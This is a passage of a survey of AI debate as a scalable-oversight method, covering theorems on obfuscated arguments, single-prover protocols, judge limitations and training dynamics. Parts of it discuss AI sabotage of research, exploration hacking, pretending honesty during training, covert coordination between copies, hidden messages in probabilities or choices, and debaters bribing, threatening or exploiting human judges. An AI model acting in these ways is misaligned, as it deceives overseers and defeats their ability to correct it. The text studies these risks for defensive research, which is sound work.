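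They point out that the growth with *ρ*ᵈ was already known for trees with separate leaves. It follows from *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013), which studies how this quantity changes when the inputs of one function are the outputs of others. Under fairly general conditions, the sensitivities multiply. The new proof covers a checker that can talk to Alice, and gives an explicit limit on how well that checker can do.

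The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgement because Bob predicts all the others, but Li and colleagues note that using it on this tree would take time proportional to *q*ᵈ. With sampling, if Bob can predict human judgements reliably, he could go through the 242 debates using his own predictions for the leaves and ask a person only about an answer he expects to be wrong. This would need only one human judgement, but the lower bound would still apply to the number of leaves Bob considers.

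### Arguments with no stable form

A conjunction of *q* subclaims has a sensitivity of *q*, so in a tree built only from conjunctions, *ρ*ᵈ equals the number of leaves. If each conjunction has nine subclaims and the tree is four levels deep, a checker with the error rates above would need at least 0.95 × 6,561 questions, or 6,233, so sampling is no better than checking almost every leaf.

The debate about the primes up to 100 was of this kind. Alice split each count into two, and both parts had to be right. The weights give each half equal probability, so over seven rounds Bob catches her in one debate out of 128 on average, the same rate as when he guessed.

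Developers could accept such arguments by raising *ρ* to *q*, but this is feasible only for small trees. With a lower *ρ*, Alice loses as soon as she offers a conjunction that is too long, even if every part is true. The sensitivity test is a precise version of Barnes's remedy of ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had asked whether protocols like theirs need stability. The lower bound shows that they do if the checker can learn only from black-box judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest separating exact arguments from uncertain ones, so that debaters write mathematical subclaims as Lean proofs, which a computer can check, and debate only the rest. This would help with long proofs, but not with a legal or scientific argument that depends on every one of its uncertain steps.

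Protocols may be able to beat the bound in practice, because the bound assumes a checker that knows very little. The proof assumes that any leaf judgement can change without affecting the others, but in practice the answers are often connected. For example, when a large number has two unknown prime factors, the remainder test shows that some range must contain a factor, so a checker can reject Alice's claim that the number is prime without asking about any range. A trained Bob would also know a lot about how people judge before the debate begins, whereas the proof's checker must work for any possible judgements.

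Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or exploit the limits on her computation. Classical proof systems do much better when the verifier can inspect the computation it is checking. Inspecting human judgement this way would require something like reading its code, which Li and colleagues consider implausible, but a weaker departure from the black-box assumption might be enough.

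## What the theorems assume about the human judge

The lower bound on the number of questions holds only if nobody can examine how people reach their judgements. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate makes the same assumption by treating people as an oracle.

The theorems also need the oracle's answers to be correct, which they are by definition. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the protocols treat human judgements as defining what is correct. In the debate about the bill with 1,000 clauses, "acceptable" meant that people would say no clause gives anyone an improper power. If everyone who read clause 618 misunderstood it, the bill would still count as acceptable under the theorem, and Alice would win.

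In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving lists the theory's assumptions. Let *M* be a long program that asks people, *H*, questions, and let *M*(*H*) be its output. The theory assumes that *M*(*H*) would be safe, but that *M* is too long to run in full, so a protocol such as debate has to skip steps. A debate theorem shows that the protocol still reaches the same verdict as *M*(*H*), but not that this verdict is right.

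### Why a protocol has to work with any oracle

Nobody can write human judgement down as a program, so a theorem about human judges has to hold whatever function the oracle computes. Complexity theorists say that such a result *relativises*, meaning that it remains true when the judge and the debaters all have access to the same oracle. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute claims that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

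The theorem that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE relativises. In its proof, the judge runs a program at the end of the debate, and the same proof works if that program asks a person questions.

In an *interactive proof*, a single prover tries to convince a fast verifier who can toss coins. Adi Shamir proved that such a verifier can check any claim in PSPACE, a famous result known as IP = PSPACE. This doesn't establish that debate can do without Bob, the second debater, because Shamir's proof doesn't relativise, meaning that it doesn't carry over when the verifier can query an arbitrary oracle.

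Suppose Alice claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for all values of *x* and *y*. This is false, because both might be false. With two variables the verifier could try all four cases, but with 100 there would be 2¹⁰⁰, so the verifier uses algebra instead:

1. The verifier writes true as 1, false as 0, and "*x* or *y*" as *φ*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*. Alice's claim becomes that the four values of *φ* multiply to 1.
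2. Alice states the polynomial *P*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*, 0) × *φ*(*x*, 1). The true polynomial is *P*(*x*) = *x*, but then *P*(0) × *P*(1) = 0, which refutes her. She lies and says that *P*(*x*) is always 1.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and does all further arithmetic using remainders after division by 101. Alice now has to defend *P*(37) = 1, although the true value is 37.
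4. She states *φ*(37, *y*) as a polynomial in *y*. The true one is 37 − 36*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 multiply to 37. She needs a product of 1, so she lies again and says that it is always 1.
5. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 5, and calculates *φ*(37, 5) = 37 + 5 − 185 = −143, which leaves a remainder of 59. Alice said 1, so the verifier rejects her claim.

Alice escapes detection only if a random number is a point where her false polynomial agrees with the true one. Different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so her chance here is at most 3 in 101, and drawing from a larger range of numbers makes it negligible. The random numbers serve the same purpose as Bob's choices in a debate.

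The difficulty is in step 5, where the verifier calculates *φ*(37, 5). It can do this because it has the formula and can rewrite it as arithmetic. Suppose instead that *x* and *y* say whether a contract includes an arbitration clause and a confidentiality clause, and that *φ* is a person's judgement of whether the contract is fair. The person can judge the four possible contracts, but there is no contract in which *x* is 37. We could extend the judgement to such values if we had its code, but we can only ask the person questions.

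A cleverer proof wouldn't remove this difficulty entirely. *How to Avoid Debate* credits Barbara, Chiesa and Guan with proving that no interactive proof with one prover relativises for all computations. If a program's output depends on every one of many answers from a random oracle, the verifier has to check them all, unless it can rely on a second debater, Bob, to point to the wrong one.

### Checking one AI system without an opponent

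In *How to Avoid Debate*, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi want to remove the second debater, Bob, because they doubt debate's assumptions that the two AI systems are equally able and have the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. They avoid the impossibility result by restricting either the program or the oracle.

Their first restriction is that the program must be *ε-robust*, meaning its output stays the same if up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer leads the program to ask different questions later, the oracle still answers those correctly, except for any that are also among the errors.

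Suppose a program judges 10,000 studies and reports whether most of them support a conclusion. For every conclusion it might examine, either at least 6,000 studies support it or at most 4,000 do. Changing 500 answers can't reverse the result, so the program is 5% robust. Alice proves that it outputs yes as follows:

1. She runs the program, records every question and answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. She can later reveal any entry with a proof that it matches the fingerprint, but cannot feasibly change one.
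2. She proves that she knows a record that matches the fingerprint and makes the program output yes. This uses a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which lets a verifier check a long computation very quickly.
3. The verifier picks 2/*ε* entries at random, here 40, and Alice reveals them.
4. People answer those 40 questions. The verifier rejects if any answer differs from Alice's.

Kilian's method needs the program's code, but Alice's record already contains the human answers, so the proof in step 2 only has to cover ordinary computation. Only step 4 involves people, and it would still take 40 human judgements if there were a million studies. If more than 5% of Alice's answers are wrong, 40 random checks miss all the errors with probability at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If at most 5% are wrong, robustness guarantees that the output is still right.

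In an example this simple, a person could sample 40 studies and ignore Alice. The protocol is more useful when a lot of ordinary computation connects the questions, or when later questions depend on earlier answers.

An Alice with unlimited computing power could forge the fingerprint, so Chen, Kalai and Xi design other protocols for that case. These use a type of proof in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record, and rejects the record if it is far from every acceptable one. Alice supplies the entries, people check the answers, and Alice then proves that the answers are to the right questions. When questions depend on earlier answers, that proof would also involve human judgement, so the protocol works backwards through the levels of dependence with a separate proof for each. Alice sends a checksum of every level at the start so she can't change the record later.

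In the table, *d* is the number of levels, and the question counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Theorem | What it requires | Cheating Alice's computing power | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | *ε*-robust program, independent questions | Unlimited | 1/*ε* |
| 4.5 | *ε*-robust program, dependent questions | Unlimited | *d*/*ε* |
| 4.10 | *ε*-robust program, dependent questions | Polynomial time | 1/*ε* |
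| 5.4 | Low-degree oracle | Polynomial time | 1 |

Protection against an unlimited Alice also requires computing time from the verifier. In Theorem 4.1, this time includes a term that grows with the product of *ε*, the number of questions in the program, and the depth of its circuit. For a million questions and a depth of 100, an *ε* of 5% means about 20 human judgements and 5 million steps, before constants and logarithmic factors. Reducing *ε* to 0.01% cuts that term to 10,000 steps but requires 10,000 judgements. The cryptographic protocol of Theorem 4.10 avoids this trade-off.

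Theorem 5.4 puts no condition on the program. Instead, it requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree that the verifier can evaluate at any number, including numbers that correspond to no real question. This supplies what was missing from step 5 of the algebraic proof:

1. Alice makes one polynomial, *G*, that passes through all the program's questions, and another, *F*, that gives the oracle's answer to whatever *G* produces. She sends a fingerprint of each.
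2. She proves that the program outputs yes with these questions and answers.
3. The verifier picks a random number *u*, and Alice reveals *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*).
4. The verifier asks the oracle about *G*(*u*) and rejects if the answer isn't *F*(*u*).

If any of Alice's answers is false, *F* is not the true polynomial, so their values differ almost everywhere. For a program with a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a choice of 2¹²⁸ numbers, a single question has about a 3 in 10³¹ chance of missing the error.

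Human judgement isn't known to have this low-degree polynomial structure. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest using a database such as the web as the oracle, because we can extend any database to a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random number generally depends on every entry, so computing that one value requires processing the whole database. They describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

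Without Bob, the guarantee no longer depends on two systems being equally capable or refusing to collude, but the program must be robust. The bill with 1,000 clauses is not robust, because one bad clause changes the verdict. *ε* would have to be below 1/1,000, and the verifier would check about 2,000 entries, more than the bill contains, whereas one human judgement was enough with an honest Bob.

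The program must also be robust on every question it might receive. If 4,999 of the 10,000 studies supported a conclusion, Alice could reverse the result with two lies that 40 checks would almost certainly miss. Li and colleagues' sensitivity test would reject such a close vote.

The verifier also needs a description of the program from the start, which rules out tasks that people don't know how to break down in advance. Chen, Kalai and Xi list this as an open problem. They also leave experiments with the protocols and the question of which realistic oversight tasks are robust for future work.

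### A judge with limited patience

The failure with RSA-2048 would disappear if the debaters could factor large numbers. Kovařík and Carey study failures that would remain even with perfect debaters. In their *feature debate*, the world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and the question is what value some function *f* of these features takes.

1. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer between 0 and 1.
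2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, *N* each. The judge can verify one feature per debate, so the debaters gain nothing by lying about them.
3. The judge starts with the correct probabilities for all possible worlds and updates them correctly, but treats the revealed features as if the debaters had not selected them strategically.
4. Alice's payoff is the distance from the judge's final estimate to Bob's answer, minus the distance to her own. Bob gets the negative of this.

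If *f* depends on at most *N* features, every optimal answer is true, because either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features. With one more relevant feature, this guarantee can fail completely. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

**Unfair questions.** Suppose the question is whether 11 features all equal 1. Each feature equals 1 in only 1% of possible worlds, and each debater can make ten statements. In the actual world, all 11 equal 1. Alice reveals ten of them, and Bob talks about something else. The judge still gives the last feature a 1% chance of equaling 1, so the final estimate is 0.01. Both debaters therefore do best by answering 0.01, although the correct answer is 1.

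**Unstable debates.** Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the 11 features equal 1. If each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's estimate stays at ½ until the last feature is known. Both debaters do best by answering ½, which is always wrong. If each feature has a 1% chance of being 1, but all 11 are 1, the judge's estimate that the number is odd starts at 10% and moves to 91%, 8% and 93% as the debaters reveal the first three features, so the judge keeps siding with whoever spoke last.

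Bob can distract the judge by revealing an unlikely problem, such as a failed sensor. The judge's estimate drops sharply and recovers only when Alice reveals an equally unlikely fix, such as a working backup. If Bob has five such problems and Alice needs two statements to answer each, she uses up all ten of her statements.

Developers can test for some of these failures by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate's outcome is probably far from the truth. In the model, the worst error under optimal play is at least half the gap between the estimates from the two orders.

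The order makes no difference when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Each piece then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so each debater presents their strongest evidence. But the judge can still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the odds start even, four facts support yes by factors of 10, 5, 5 and 5, and two support no by factors of 20 and 4.

| Statements per debater | Odds of yes to no | Probability of yes |
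|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 to 80 | 38% |
| 3 | 250 to 80 | 76% |
| 4 | 1,250 to 80 | 94% |

With two statements each, the judge leans towards no because Alice has time to present only half of her evidence. Kovařík and Carey show that the judge can get close to the truth sooner if the importance of features falls quickly. If each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before, the error after 100 rounds is at most about a thousandth of the function's possible range.

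These failures come from the limit on what the judge can take in, so making the debaters more capable wouldn't fix them and could make manipulation worse. Kovařík and Carey warn that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or use bribes and threats, which can work as long as the judge believes them.

Imperfect debaters cause different problems. A stronger debater may win with the wrong answer, and a losing debater may complicate the argument to make the result more random. Matching the debaters more closely or training them better could reduce both problems.

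### Errors that people share

Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making a program robust by rephrasing its questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works if people make mistakes independently. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of being right about what happens to the water level when the ice cube melts. A majority of 101 people will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. But if 70% of people share the same misconception about floating ice, the majority will be wrong almost every time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority even more likely.

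Even independent mistakes can create a substantial risk of rejecting a true claim if one failed check is enough to reject it. Zhang and colleagues model a person who makes errors while checking an AI system's claim. They guarantee that the person accepts a true claim with a probability at least equal to the product of the probabilities that each check is done correctly. If people carry out each of 40 checks correctly 99% of the time, and Alice always responds adequately, that product is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Adding checks protects better against false claims, but it also gives the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

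Shared errors are likely to matter most on the tasks where developers want scalable oversight. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that for research tasks that are vague and hard to supervise, human approval doesn't indicate correctness. According to the accompanying post, debate may not work for such tasks because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence with correlated errors.

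Irving distinguishes what *M* must do about each kind of error. To see through random errors, it has to ask about the same thing often enough. To avoid a systematic error, it has to ask different questions, for instance by replacing a question about floating ice with one about weighing the displaced water. He considers this a lot to demand of *M*, and proposes changing the debate instead, under a weaker assumption about people:

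*H* is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions drawn from a distribution *μ*

Nobody needs to know which questions people answer wrongly. An extra rule lets Bob choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction *ε* of *μ*, and whenever a person is asked one of them, Bob may replace the answer with any other. If the debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds despite errors on any such set.

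Suppose Alice argues that a medicine is safe using people's judgements of animal studies, clinical trials and chemical analyses. These make up 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.3% of *μ*, and *ε* is 0.5%. If her argument needs all three judgements, Bob can defeat it by replacing any one of them. If any two are enough, he has to replace at least two, which would take at least 0.7% of *μ*. That is more than *ε*, so Alice wins.

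The result depends heavily on whether *μ* is the distribution of questions people normally face or the distribution of questions trained debaters put to them. People might be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they have to assume that people are reliable on those unfamiliar questions. They may not know the distribution of ordinary questions.

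A commenter on the post points out that the rule may also be too strict. Suppose the oracle determines whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The programs relevant to that debate are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so if Bob can choose his set after seeing the question, he can replace every useful answer. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. The same would happen in a debate about any narrow subject if *μ* covers everything people discuss.

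Bob's set may also be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The protocol resets Cliff before each question and asks him whether Bob may replace the answer. It also tests Cliff on random questions from *μ* to check that he doesn't say yes too often. But Cliff has to work out in advance which human judgements to distrust, which could be very hard because of the debaters' limits. Even if Cliff could do this perfectly, the human errors would remain. Irving is also unsure how much of the guarantee still holds when the debaters have limited computation, because Bob could then choose only sets that he can describe efficiently.

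The same commenter raises a more basic difficulty in choosing *ε*, which is how to measure it when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. One reply suggests giving a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, which provides some evidence if the developers know *μ*. Another suggests raising *ε* until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it slightly. This would find the largest error rate that the developers can guard against while the system still makes progress, but people's actual error rate could be higher.

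## Whether training can reach the equilibrium

Even with a judge who never makes a mistake, an equilibrium theorem only describes debaters who can't do better by changing strategy alone. Developers have to reach an equilibrium by training, which starts with a model that argues badly and changes it a little after each batch of debates. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of learning lead to an equilibrium, but those proofs don't cover neural networks.

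### Learning with low regret

A player's *regret* is how much more the player would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. If Alice plays *a*₁, *a*₂, … against Bob's *b*₁, *b*₂, …, and *u* is her payoff, then

regret = maxₐ Σ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does.

When two such learners play a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Suppose Alice has averaged 0.2 per round and each player's regret is 0.01 per round. Against the strategies Bob used, no fixed strategy would have earned Alice more than 0.21. Against the strategies Alice used, no fixed strategy of Bob's would have held her below 0.19. So if each player now picks a past round at random and repeats the strategy they used in it, neither can expect to gain more than 0.02 by switching to another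 strategy.

This is a result about averages, and the players' current strategies may never settle down. Take the earlier game in which Alice hides an error in one of two parts and Bob inspects one. If both always choose the best reply to the opponent's last move, they go round in a cycle:

| Round | Alice's error is in | Bob inspects | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part 1 | Part 1 | Bob |
| 2 | Part 2 | Part 1 | Alice |
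| 3 | Part 2 | Part 2 | Bob |
| 4 | Part 1 | Part 2 | Alice |

Round 5 is the same as round 1. Over the cycle, each player chooses each part half the time, as in the equilibrium, but both players' choices in any given round are completely predictable.

Developers normally keep only the final version of a network, which could come from any point in such a cycle. To get the average, they would have to save many versions and pick one at random for each debate. Averaging the networks' weights wouldn't work, because the resulting network might argue in a way that none of the saved versions did.

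Neural networks may not have low regret. Training makes small changes to the weights that raise the reward, so a network can get stuck with a strategy that every small change makes worse, even if a very different strategy would earn much more. Training also gives rewards only for the statements the network made, not for the alternatives it could have made.

Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time. Equilibria are easy to compute when all strategies fit in a table, but they acknowledge that debate strategies don't. They also warn that training could be slow if a model has to turn its rules of thumb into very large argument trees.

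### Games with too many strategies to list

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies no-regret learning when each player has *N* possible statements and *N* is enormous. If a statement is 1,000 bits long, *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best methods have a regret of about √(*T* ln *N*) after *T* rounds, so, ignoring constants, about 7 million rounds would bring the regret per round down to 0.01. That many rounds might be feasible, but standard methods also do some computation for every possible statement in every round, which is infeasible.

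Chen and colleagues therefore assume that each player has an *optimisation oracle*, which finds in a single step the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. This oracle is different from the one that represents human judgement. Even with the optimisation oracle, no efficient algorithm can avoid a regret of about √*N* in some games.

The guarantee requires a *smooth* oracle, which adds a random number to each statement's past total before choosing the highest. In the hidden-error game, if Alice always puts her error in the part that Bob has inspected less often, Bob can predict her choice and catch her every time. Adding enough noise to her totals prevents him from doing this.

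With a smooth oracle, a method published by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2005 has regret O(√(*T* ln *N*)) and calls the oracle once per round. The main theorem of Chen and colleagues adds a similar bound on *internal regret*, which is what a player would have gained by replacing every use of one particular statement with another. Their algorithm calls the oracle about *T* log *T* times per round. Low internal regret is useful in games that aren't zero-sum, but low ordinary regret is enough for debate because debate is zero-sum.

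The oracle removes the difficulty that makes obfuscated arguments possible. If Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, Bob's best reply is to name a factor, so an oracle that found his best reply would factor the number in one step. A trained debater can only approximate such an oracle, and the theorem doesn't cover approximations that miss the replies that are hard to find.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps language models debate. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge in debates about 100 multiple-choice questions on long passages, which only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. The judge's probabilities served as the debaters' rewards. The researchers added noise to the rewards each debater saw, made the debaters choose their words more randomly, or did both.

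Doing both increased the share of correct verdicts compared with debates without noise (*p* = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because the experiment tested three kinds of noise on only 100 questions, and the result would not pass the usual correction for three comparisons. The experiment also involved no training, so it doesn't show whether debaters that learn approach an equilibrium.

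### How often to train each debater

The type of equilibrium affects how developers should train the debaters. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice. Her rewards then come from debates in which he plays close to his best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't say how many updates this takes.

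Suppose Bob overestimates how often Alice's subclaims about friction are true, and she learns to exploit this. If both debaters learn at the same rate, she may have moved on to subclaims about pressure by the time he corrects his mistake, so training would keep rewarding her for finding his latest weakness. If Bob has time to correct each mistake before Alice changes her strategy, she learns that lies get little reward once he has adapted to them.

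The 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues doesn't need this schedule, because Bob samples subclaims by the same rule whatever strategy Alice uses. A developer could program Bob and train only Alice. If Bob is trained instead, he has to learn the rule, and until he does, Alice may have little incentive to become honest.

### What a small reward gap costs

Alice also needs enough debates to detect that honesty earns a higher reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that this takes about *ρ*ᵈ debates in prover-estimator debate, but that could be far too low if the judge makes random errors.

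Suppose the final human judgement is wrong 1% of the time, and each error changes Alice's payoff by 1. Her payoffs then have a standard deviation of about 0.1 from these errors alone. If honesty earns Δ more than lying on average, the difference is twice its standard error after about

8 × 0.1² / Δ²

debates with each strategy. The table uses *ρ* = 3 and a gap of 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹.

| Rounds of splitting | Reward gap | *ρ*ᵈ | Debates needed with 1% random errors |
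|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/27 | 9 | about 60 |
| 4 | 1/243 | 81 | about 4,700 |
| 10 | 1/177,147 | 59,049 | about 2.5 billion |

If the gap is ten times smaller, training needs a hundred times as many debates. Developers can spread these debates over many small updates, but with far fewer in total, the judge's random errors would affect Alice's training more than the reward for honesty would.

### Why checking an answer is different from learning it

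Lechner and colleagues argue that earlier theory mostly explains how a judge can certify an answer and neglects how a model learns to produce it. For example, a judge can quickly check a completed logic puzzle, but that doesn't teach a model to solve the next one.

They also doubt that AI systems' main advantage over people will be raw computing power. If a system seems to solve problems that are intractable in general, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. A theory of debate should then explain how debaters learn such things from the judge's verdicts.

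In their model, each round has four steps:

1. The environment poses a question.
2. Alice answers yes or no.
3. Alice and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments.
4. The judge states which answer the arguments support.

The debaters never find out whether Alice's answer was right. They have a list of possible judges that includes the real one, and must use the verdicts to narrow it down. The theorems concern the total number of wrong answers Alice gives over all the rounds, and put no limit on the debaters' computation.

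A debater can win without being right. In one example, Alice and Bob debate a single question, and Alice can use either of two arguments. If she uses the conclusive one, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says, but if she uses the other, the judge gives whichever answer Bob names. Alice starts with a random answer and argument, keeps them when she wins, and switches when she loses.

If Bob always names the same answer as Alice, she has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, in which case she wins every debate with the wrong answer. If Bob always names the opposite answer, she is wrong at most 1.5 times on average, however long the debates continue.

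Training Bob only to minimise his worst-case losses wouldn't stop him from always agreeing with Alice. In the worst case, Alice always has the right answer and a conclusive argument for it, so Bob loses every debate whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues instead count only Bob's losses in debates he could have won as his regret. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most Alice's regret plus Bob's. A developer therefore can't tell from Alice's win rate alone whether training has worked. But Bob's regret is hard to measure, because that requires knowing which debates he could have won.

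Lechner and colleagues also consider debaters who work together to learn the right answers. They define the *debate learning dimension*, a number that depends on the list of possible judges and the length of the debates. They prove that it equals the lowest limit on mistakes that these debaters can guarantee without randomising.

In another example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time. The debaters don't know the answer to one special question, but the judge reveals it after any debate about it. For all the other questions, Alice knows the answer but has to guess which argument will convince the judge, and in the worst case she can't avoid losing half of those debates. Her worst case gets no worse if she keeps guessing at random on the special question even after the judge reveals the answer,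 so that strategy counts as optimal.

Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to explore training with cooperating debaters. But an opposing Alice could also remember the answer to the special question after the first verdict. Her worst-case regret would be the same, and she would make at most one mistake. The example shows that minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning, but not that opponents can't learn. Cooperation also assumes that both debaters want the right answer, which is what debate training is supposed to achieve.

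Suppose the answer to a question is yes if at least one of 40 possible arguments convinces the judge, and no otherwise. Each debate tests two arguments. If all the verdicts are correct, the debaters can test every argument in 20 debates and make at most ten mistakes.

Now suppose up to 100 verdicts may be wrong. A convincing argument could fail 100 times before it succeeds, so the debaters may have to test each argument 101 times. Lechner and colleagues' construction implies about 500 wrong answers on average over 2,000 debates, so an error rate of at most 5% in the verdicts leads to an error rate of about 25% in the answers.

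In general, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times the dimension. A randomised strategy for cooperating debaters keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16 times that product. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from *k* errors, the learner's error rate eventually approaches that of the feedback, but in debate it may never do so. The lower bound assumes that the wrong verdicts come at the worst possible times, so random mistakes by human judges might do less damage.

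### What a developer would have to show

The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and then returns something like a research paper. To argue that this is safe, the developer would have to defend four claims:

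1. Training has brought the debaters close to a *global* equilibrium, in which even a very different strategy wouldn't earn much more.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong at most a small fraction of the time.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

The debate theorems mainly support the second claim. For the first, it isn't enough that the reward has stopped rising, because this shows only that small changes no longer help. Buhl and colleagues think the most important remaining danger is *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids a high-reward strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. For instance, Bob might withhold a strong objection to Alice's argument because he doesn't want people to learn about it.

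Training can reinforce only behavior that the model produces. If Bob would use the objection once in a billion debates, there is a 0.1% chance that it appears at least once in a million. If it never appeared, the training curve would look the same as if no better strategy existed.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether the debaters are passing up substantial rewards:

- Sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward a debater should be able to find.
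- Train a separate model to predict how much further exploration would pay.
- Train Bob further while leaving Alice unchanged, and see whether her reward falls.
- Look inside the network for signs that some additional training data would greatly change its reward.

One advantage of the approach is that the developer doesn't need to define or detect scheming, only to show that the model isn't giving up much reward. The lack of a reliable method for showing this has been called a major gap. If the judge rewards the wrong answers, though, better exploration may only help the debaters find more ways to exploit the judge.

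The last claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires at least ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in 10 million. But an agent that chooses when to misbehave could take no bad actions in nine runs and ten in the tenth, and its average error rate would still be 0.1%. The developer therefore needs both a low average error rate and a limit on errors within each run. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre between runs to make coordination harder, but acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

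A model that seemed honest in training may also behave differently in deployment, either because it meets unfamiliar questions or because it was only pretending. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep debating the agent's answers and actions after deployment and to retrain it regularly with the same rewards. They would also submit each paper the agent finishes to several debates and use it only if it passes them all. If a false paper had a 50% chance of passing each debate, and the debates failed independently, it would pass ten debates about once in 1,000 times. But a paper that exploited a bias shared by the judges might pass them all.

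Retraining corrects a model only after it has made a mistake, so this approach works only where a few mistakes can't do serious damage. Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques make the overall argument strong.

### Honest debaters with other aims

In this safety case, honesty means giving correct answers. But many questions have more than one correct answer, and rewarding correctness doesn't determine which one the model gives. If the model can choose among 1,000 equally good designs for an experiment, its choice can carry about ten bits of information. A hundred such choices could carry about 1,000 bits, enough for a short message to another copy of the model.

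Debaters could hide information in their subclaims, a possibility Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit to a 2025 post by Jacob Pfau and Irving. A model could also use its freedom to mislead people. Buhl and colleagues note that a research paper could make only true claims but present them misleadingly, and that asking debaters whether anything in it is false might not reveal this. Debating each of the model's actions as well would help, but many small choices that each look harmless could still do harm together.

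*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses debaters who pursue a hidden aim while still doing well at their official task. In the paper's example, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe. She can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that also suggests someone neglected its maintenance, which the judge hasn't asked about.

In doubly-efficient debate with random human answers, Alice could reveal a hidden yes or no by shifting every probability she gives slightly, up for yes and down for no. Bob objects to her probability for a step only if it differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2*d*), where *d* is about 150 times the sensitivity *K*. If the shift is below 1/(16*d*), Alice's chance of winning changes by only about one percentage point.

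Each shift reveals almost nothing, but the information accumulates. Holland and colleagues prove that over *T* steps, shifts of size Δ reveal information at least proportional to Δ²*T*, up to the point where the judge could work out the whole secret. With *K* = 1, the largest shift this result allows is about 0.0004, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. This method would reveal very little in a debate of 1,000 steps. A model that can choose its own evidence or wording, as in the bridge example, may be able to reveal much more.

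To limit this, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's probabilities are consistently too high or too low over the last *W* steps. This catches steady shifts of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, so a window of 256 steps catches a shift of 1/(16*d*). An Alice who shifts her probabilities this much wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least three in five. However, the judge has to do more work, because each objection requires checking the whole window.

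The rule also depends only on the average shift. Alice could therefore raise some probabilities and lower others in a pattern that averages to zero, and someone who knew the pattern could still read the message.

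## What trained debaters have done

Three tests would help to show whether trained debaters are close to an honest equilibrium.

In a *skill test*, we compare debates between weaker debaters with debates between stronger ones. If the honest side wins more often as both debaters improve, training them to win also favours the truth. If the honest side wins less often, further training will make the verdicts less reliable.

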